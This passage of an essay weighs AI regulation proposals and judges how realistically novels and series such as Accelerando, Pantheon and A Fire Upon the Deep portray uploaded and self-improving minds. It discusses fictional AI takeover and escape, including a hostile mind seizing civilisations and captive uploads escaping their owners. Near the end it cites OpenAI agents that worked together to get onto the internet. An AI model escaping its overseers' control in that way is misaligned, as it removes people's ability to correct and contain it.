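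David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big developers can spread the fixed costs, while businesses with many small custom models can't. This objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against a waiting period for the most advanced models, because few small companies build those models. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House, but there were no new laws.

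OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a different kind of limit, a shared cap on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before raising it. A cap could do more than a wait to keep brain emulations competitive, because they probably need decades to catch up and a wait gains them only months. But regulators would need a way to measure how far an AI's intelligence exceeds a person's, and researchers have not agreed on one.

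## How realistic are the self-improving and uploaded minds of fiction?

Many people first meet uploaded and self-improving minds in science fiction, and so did some of the researchers who now study them. Five questions help to judge how realistic such a story is:

1. Does self-improvement happen at a plausible pace? It may be very fast, but each round takes at least some time.
2. Do the minds need computers and energy, and do their signals take time to travel?
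3. Can the minds copy themselves, and do the copies behave as copies probably would?
4. Does the leading mind have rivals?
5. Do the engineered minds have motives of their own, or has the author given them human pride, boredom and longing for freedom?

A story can fail all five and still be a very good story. The discussion below gives away several endings.

### Stories in which engineered minds win

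Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through the twenty-first century and beyond. The first uploads are spiny lobsters, which escape from a laboratory's computers and ask for help. Later a young woman called Amber and 62 others upload themselves to crew a starship the size of a drinks can. By the time they get home, superhuman minds known as the Vile Offspring control the inner solar system and are turning its planets into computers. People can't compete in the new economy, whether they are uploads or not, and many become refugees. To take part, they would need mental surgery so drastic that they would stop being human.

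That last detail is the most realistic thing in the book. Stross's uploads can think quickly and copy themselves, but they fall behind because keeping up would mean giving up the brain's design. He also gives the winners many competitors, including companies that have become minds.

Even dismantling a planet is less absurd than it sounds. Lifting all of Mercury's mass out of its own gravity would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Suppose the builders start with solar-powered factories that use one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and double them once a year, as Forethought estimated for robot factories on Earth. They would have used that much energy after about 45 years. If even a tenth of that energy turned into heat at the surface, the surface would melt in the last few years, so the builders would have to slow down. But the job might still take only decades or centuries.

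Light takes about 17 minutes to cross Earth's orbit, so a shell of computers that size could house a huge population but could not think quickly as a single mind. Stross uses a similar limit to explain why superhuman aliens have not visited us. They would lose too much bandwidth by leaving home. His wormholes are much less plausible. So are his uploaded lobsters, because researchers have yet to emulate a worm with 300 neurons. A lobster's brain alone would hardly be able to run a spaceship, but Stross does have the lobsters absorb another program.

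Engineered minds also prevail in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, but there they look after people. AIs called Minds control the ships and artificial worlds of the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes them as having "almost infinite scope and power". Banks (1994) wrote in *A Few Notes on the Culture* that the ships do not need their human passengers, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Fetlińska notes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that the machines are the protagonists of the novel *Excession* (1996).

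The Minds win because AIs have designed other AIs for nearly all of the Culture's nine thousand years. By the time of the novels, daily life has hardly changed for thousands of years and the Minds already understand the laws of physics well, which would make sense if self-improvement had levelled off long ago. But Banks avoids the speed-of-light limit by having the Minds think in hyperspace, where light travels faster. He considered AI much more likely than faster-than-light travel.

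Banks gave more thought than most authors to what an AI would want. Culture AIs want to live, to understand things and to enjoy their own thoughts, because their designers made them that way. A few turn out badly, and the others offer them a choice of redesign, a restricted role or exile. This arrangement is sensible as long as the other AIs can recognise a faulty one and are strong enough to make it choose.

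Banks's reassurance about self-copying machines is weaker. He argued that an AI would find it "boring" to fill the galaxy with copies of itself. The Minds would be bored because their designers gave them curiosity, but an AI designed without curiosity could not get bored, and one such AI would be enough to start the copying. Banks accepted that this happens now and then in the Culture's galaxy, and expected wiser machines to alter the copier's software and make friends with it. They would need to notice it early, because if the copies doubled every month, one machine would become 4,096 after a year.

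### Stories in which uploads come first

In Dennis E. Taylor's Bobiverse novels (2016 onwards), a dead software engineer called Bob wakes up as the control system of a self-replicating space probe. He copies himself, explores other stars and helps the survivors of a war on Earth move to new planets. Uploads like Bob have no engineered rivals at first. SelfAwarePatterns' *Not Till We Are Lost* (2025), a review of the fifth book, notes that AI has "eluded human science" even though uploading works. In that book, a group of Bobs tries to build an AI called Thoth with advice from a friendly alien AI. They cut corners, and Thoth seems to behave much like the dangerous AIs of other stories.

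The first Bobiverse novel, published in the same year as Hanson's *The Age of Em*, also has emulations arrive before artificial minds, which is unlikely. The Bobs then take oddly long to build an artificial mind, given that they can assign as many copies of a trained programmer to the work as they like.

Taylor handles copying better. Each Bob has a slightly different personality, and after enough copying the differences lead to open conflict. This fits Sotala's doubt that copies would automatically cooperate. According to SelfAwarePatterns, the Bobs suspect that quantum entanglement causes the differences, but years of separate experience would be enough to explain them. The story also takes other liberties with physics, including an engine that needs no exhaust and messages that travel faster than light.

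The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023), based on short stories by Ken Liu, also starts with uploads. Two technology companies scan people's brains, which kills them, and put the copies to work. One company repeatedly wipes the memory of an uploaded engineer, Vinod Chanda, so he keeps reliving the same working day. Governments then make uploads too, and an arms race begins. The engineered mind, Safe Surf, starts as a program for destroying uploads. It becomes conscious, kills many people, and leaves for space after Caspian, a young uploaded man, persuades it to go and learn. Centuries later it has become a higher being, while an uploaded woman called Maddie runs billions of simulated worlds. Both kinds of mind do well in the end, although Safe Surf seems to have gone further.

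Much of the first season is plausible. Scanning a whole brain in enough detail would indeed kill its owner, and Shulman suggested restarting tired emulations from a rested copy long before the series showed what that might be like for the copy. The uploads also have a flaw that damages their minds faster the more processing power they use. Caspian traces it to memory, which is roughly where real emulation is weakest, since nobody yet knows all the rules by which a brain changes as it learns. The uploads become more productive when engineers restore the emotional parts of their brains, which shows how hard it could be to remove the parts of a mind that look unnecessary.

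The hardware is much less plausible. The heroes keep Maddie's uploaded father on servers in a basement, but a real emulation might need 20,000 H100 chips, which would use about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes. The timing of the series was also unlucky. Its first season, in which companies have working uploads but nothing like a general AI, ended seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

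Safe Surf's motives fail the fifth test. It asks to live among the uploads, is hurt when they refuse, and changes its plans after a moving speech. A lonely person might behave this way, but a program built to destroy software would need a reason to want company.

"Lena" (2021), a short story by the pseudonymous writer qntm, imitates an encyclopedia entry about the first working copy of a human brain, made in 2031 from a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo. The story has hardly any plot and no engineered mind to rival the copy. Most later uploads panic when they wake up, but Acevedo's is unusually cooperative, so people all over the world run it for research and routine work. Acevedo comes to regret the scan, but nobody can take the copies out of circulation.

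"Lena" does better on the tests than most of the longer works because it leaves so much out, including an intelligence explosion. The copy needs fewer resources to run as engineers learn to compress it, and gradually becomes less useful as its skills and language go out of date. Hanson similarly expected operators to go back to younger copies as old ones lost their flexibility. The story's weakest detail is that engineers shrink the file to under seven tebibytes without losing anything. A brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so that leaves about a third of a bit for each, which is not enough to record even whether the synapse is strong or weak.

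### Stories in which something stops the loop

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the idea of a technological singularity. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics vary across the galaxy. Near the centre, almost no thought is possible. Earth lies in the next region out, where people can think but true AI cannot exist. Beyond that, AI and faster-than-light travel work, and the Powers, superhuman minds that civilisations can become, live at the outer edge. Human researchers open an ancient archive and wake a hostile mind, the Blight, which takes over whole civilisations. Pham Nuwen, a man whom another Power has rebuilt from wreckage to act as its agent, destroys the Blight with a device that extends the region where AI cannot exist outwards by thousands of light years. This also strands the heroes and kills trillions.

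The human side wins, but with a weapon and instructions from superhuman minds. Nothing in real physics makes thinking harder in one part of the galaxy than another. The fictional regions also slow machines more than they slow living brains, which conveniently favours the human characters.

Other parts are more realistic. The Blight begins as stored information that somebody unwisely runs, and a dangerous AI could escape in the same way if anyone copied its files. The Blight needs time to take control of the laboratory, and meanwhile two similar minds secretly help the humans, so even newly made AIs do not automatically take the same side. Vinge also leaves most of the Powers' goals unexplained, which may be the most honest way to write about them.

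In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), most people by 2975 are software living in computers called polises. Some are descended from people who uploaded centuries earlier. Others, including the main character, Yatima, grew in software that imitates how a human brain develops, so their minds are human-derived too. The threat in the book is a natural disaster, not a villain. A burst of radiation from two neutron stars destroys Earth's atmosphere, and the software minds fare better because their computers can survive the radiation and human bodies can't.

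Egan's citizens can think about 800 times as fast as a living person, so a year of thought takes them 11 hours. The first emulations would probably run at only one to five times human speed, because they would be spread across thousands of chips and slowed by the delays between them. But Egan allows nearly a thousand years for the hardware to improve. One copy of a whole polis is only about ten centimetres long, and light crosses that distance in a third of a billionth of a second, so these delays would no longer be the problem. Nobody knows whether engineers could pack so many minds into such a small space.

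*Diaspora* is also good on what might happen when minds can edit themselves. After seeing most of Earth's people die, Yatima's friend Inoshiro installs a set of beliefs that remove any concern for the physical world. Yatima cannot argue Inoshiro out of them, because the new beliefs give Inoshiro no reason to want the old ones back. Sotala's grieving emulation got stuck in a similar way.

The slow progress is harder to believe. At 800 times human speed, a century gives each citizen 80,000 years to think. Yet one theory of physics has lasted nearly nine hundred years, and no polis has left the others far behind. Egan's partial explanation is that each polis has a charter describing what its citizens care about, and many care little for the outside world. But one polis with a charter favouring unlimited self-improvement would be enough to end the balance.

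| Work | Pace | Physical limits | Copies | Rivals | Motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accelerando* | Fast, but roughly possible | Mostly respected, except for wormholes | Common | Many | Mixed, and often strange |
| Culture novels | Levelled off long ago | Avoided through hyperspace | Uncommon | Other civilisations | Designed, but very human |
| Bobiverse | Little self-improvement | Often ignored | Drift apart and quarrel | Hostile aliens and other probes | Human, as they should be for uploads |
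| *Pantheon* | Very fast | Far too little hardware | Workers with wiped memories | Companies and governments | Human, even for Safe Surf |
| "Lena" | Slow savings in cost | Mostly respected, except for file size | Central to the story | Later uploads | Human |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Sudden, and mostly out of sight | Invented physics | Minor | Other Powers | Mostly unknown |
| *Diaspora* | Oddly slow | Mostly respected | Separate lives on separate ships | Hardly any | Human, with some editing |

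### Why human-like minds get the best parts

Of these seven works, only those by Stross and Banks have engineered minds win outright. Human-like minds do better in fiction than the technical evidence suggests, partly because readers need somebody to follow. It is hard to write a novel about an intelligence explosion that takes six weeks and leaves everyone irrelevant, so authors look for ways to hold the machines back. Vinge changed the laws of physics, and Taylor delayed the invention of AI. In Vinge's earlier novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters travel forward in time past the singularity and find everybody else gone.

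Authors also find superhuman minds hard to write. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, recalled that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their forecasts kept ending in something unknowable. Early in Vinge's career, the editor John W. Campbell turned down his proposed sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with computer-enhanced intelligence. The sequel would have given a person the same advantage, and Campbell rejected it on the grounds that nobody could write it.

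Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls that reasoning "silly", since Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an author can describe a rocket without building one but can't show a brilliant plan in detail without thinking of it. Authors can work around this by deciding how a battle ends and then giving the clever character exactly the right guess, by showing only the results and leaving out the reasoning, or by spending a month on an idea that comes to the character in a second.

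This last trick, working slowly, lets an author portray a human-like mind that runs faster, but not one that thinks better. Vinge called the first kind "weakly superhuman" and the second "strongly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. An emulation is weakly superhuman until somebody improves it, while an engineered mind might be strongly superhuman. Authors therefore find it much easier to write convincing emulations, regardless of how likely either kind of mind is in reality.

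In an interview with the magazine Lightspeed, Vinge counted at least five routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI, and thought that amplifying human intelligence was in many ways the most attractive. In the 1993 essay he also expected it to be easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. But he did not assume it would be safer. He wrote that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with millions of years of deadly competition behind it. Hardly any novelists make engineered minds kinder than uploads, though Banks comes close.

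### Did the authors believe it?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that has held up better than most of that age. He also took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his essays and talks, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

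Stross became much more sceptical. In a 2011 blog post, "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", he argued that human-like intelligence evolved to help primates survive, and that people who pay for machines have little use for most of it. He said they want software that understands their needs but isn't lazy or moody and has no plans of its own. He did not think uploading was impossible, but expected fierce religious arguments about it. He predicted that machines would become more and more attentive, without a sudden takeoff.

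This is a good argument against engineers deliberately copying human nature. It is a much weaker argument that machines won't become very capable, because an AI can do research without having a human personality. Stross assumed that human-equivalent AI would have to come before superhuman AI, but language models have developed more unevenly. They have helped to prove new mathematical results but are still worse than a good employee at choosing which findings matter.

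### What fiction does to expectations

In a 2007 essay on "generalization from fictional evidence", Yudkowsky complained that people who heard about his work on AI often replied by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He thought films influenced which possibilities people considered and how likely each one felt, even though nobody would cite a film as evidence if asked directly. Even a careful author has to choose one outcome. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability.

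Details make a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten separate developments and each has an 80% chance, the whole plot has only about an 11% chance. Forecasters who write scenarios have the same problem, though they can at least state the odds or write several versions.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, examined about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for a 2019 paper. They found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live for ever, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for freedom from work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear drifting away from each other. They also hope for power over others, but fear that the machines will rebel. Uploads belong mostly to the first pair and self-improving AI to the last. Because the hopes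 and fears match so neatly, they may reflect how people think more than how the technology would work.

With Kate Coughlan, Cave and Dihal also surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about these eight ideas. Only two of them, easier lives and longer lives, caused more excitement than concern. The survey did not record where people had first come across each idea, so it does not show that fiction caused the worry. Some of those fears would be reasonable even if nobody had written a novel about AI. A clearer sign of fiction's influence is that a quarter of people described robots when asked what AI was, since most of the AI that people use has no body.

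Fiction can mislead powerful people as well. In 2023 Stross warned that technology billionaires were trying to build the futures they had read about when young, although the writers had mostly wanted to entertain people and earn a living.

### What can a story work out that a model can't?

Yudkowsky warns against treating stories as evidence of what will happen, but they can still help us find consequences that nobody has modelled mathematically. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl is often credited with saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam as well as the car.

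Shulman's equation for emulated researchers has no term for what the researchers want. In *Pantheon*, Chanda's employer also ignores what he wants and treats him as a quantity of labour, but other captive uploads help him recover his memories and teach him to escape without alarming the staff. He later kills the man who had him uploaded. A company that relied on such workers would have to pay for guards, inspections and repairs, and each would reduce output below what the equation predicts.

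The OpenAI agents that worked together to get onto the internet make the escape in *Pantheon* look a little less far-fetched. But those agents were engineered, and had no dead families or stolen lives to be angry about. *Pantheon* assumes that captives would need a human reason to work together against their owners.

qntm's story "Lena" raises a different problem for the emulation economy. Economists can estimate what a copied worker would earn, but the answer depends on who owns the copy and whether anyone has to ask its permission. In the story, the brain of one cooperative man, Acevedo, becomes standard software because it is easier to keep using his than to persuade somebody new. Acevedo later wants to withdraw his consent. If the few people behind the many copies that Shulman and Hanson describe could do that, a large part of the workforce might disappear at once, so employers would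 have a strong reason to stop them.
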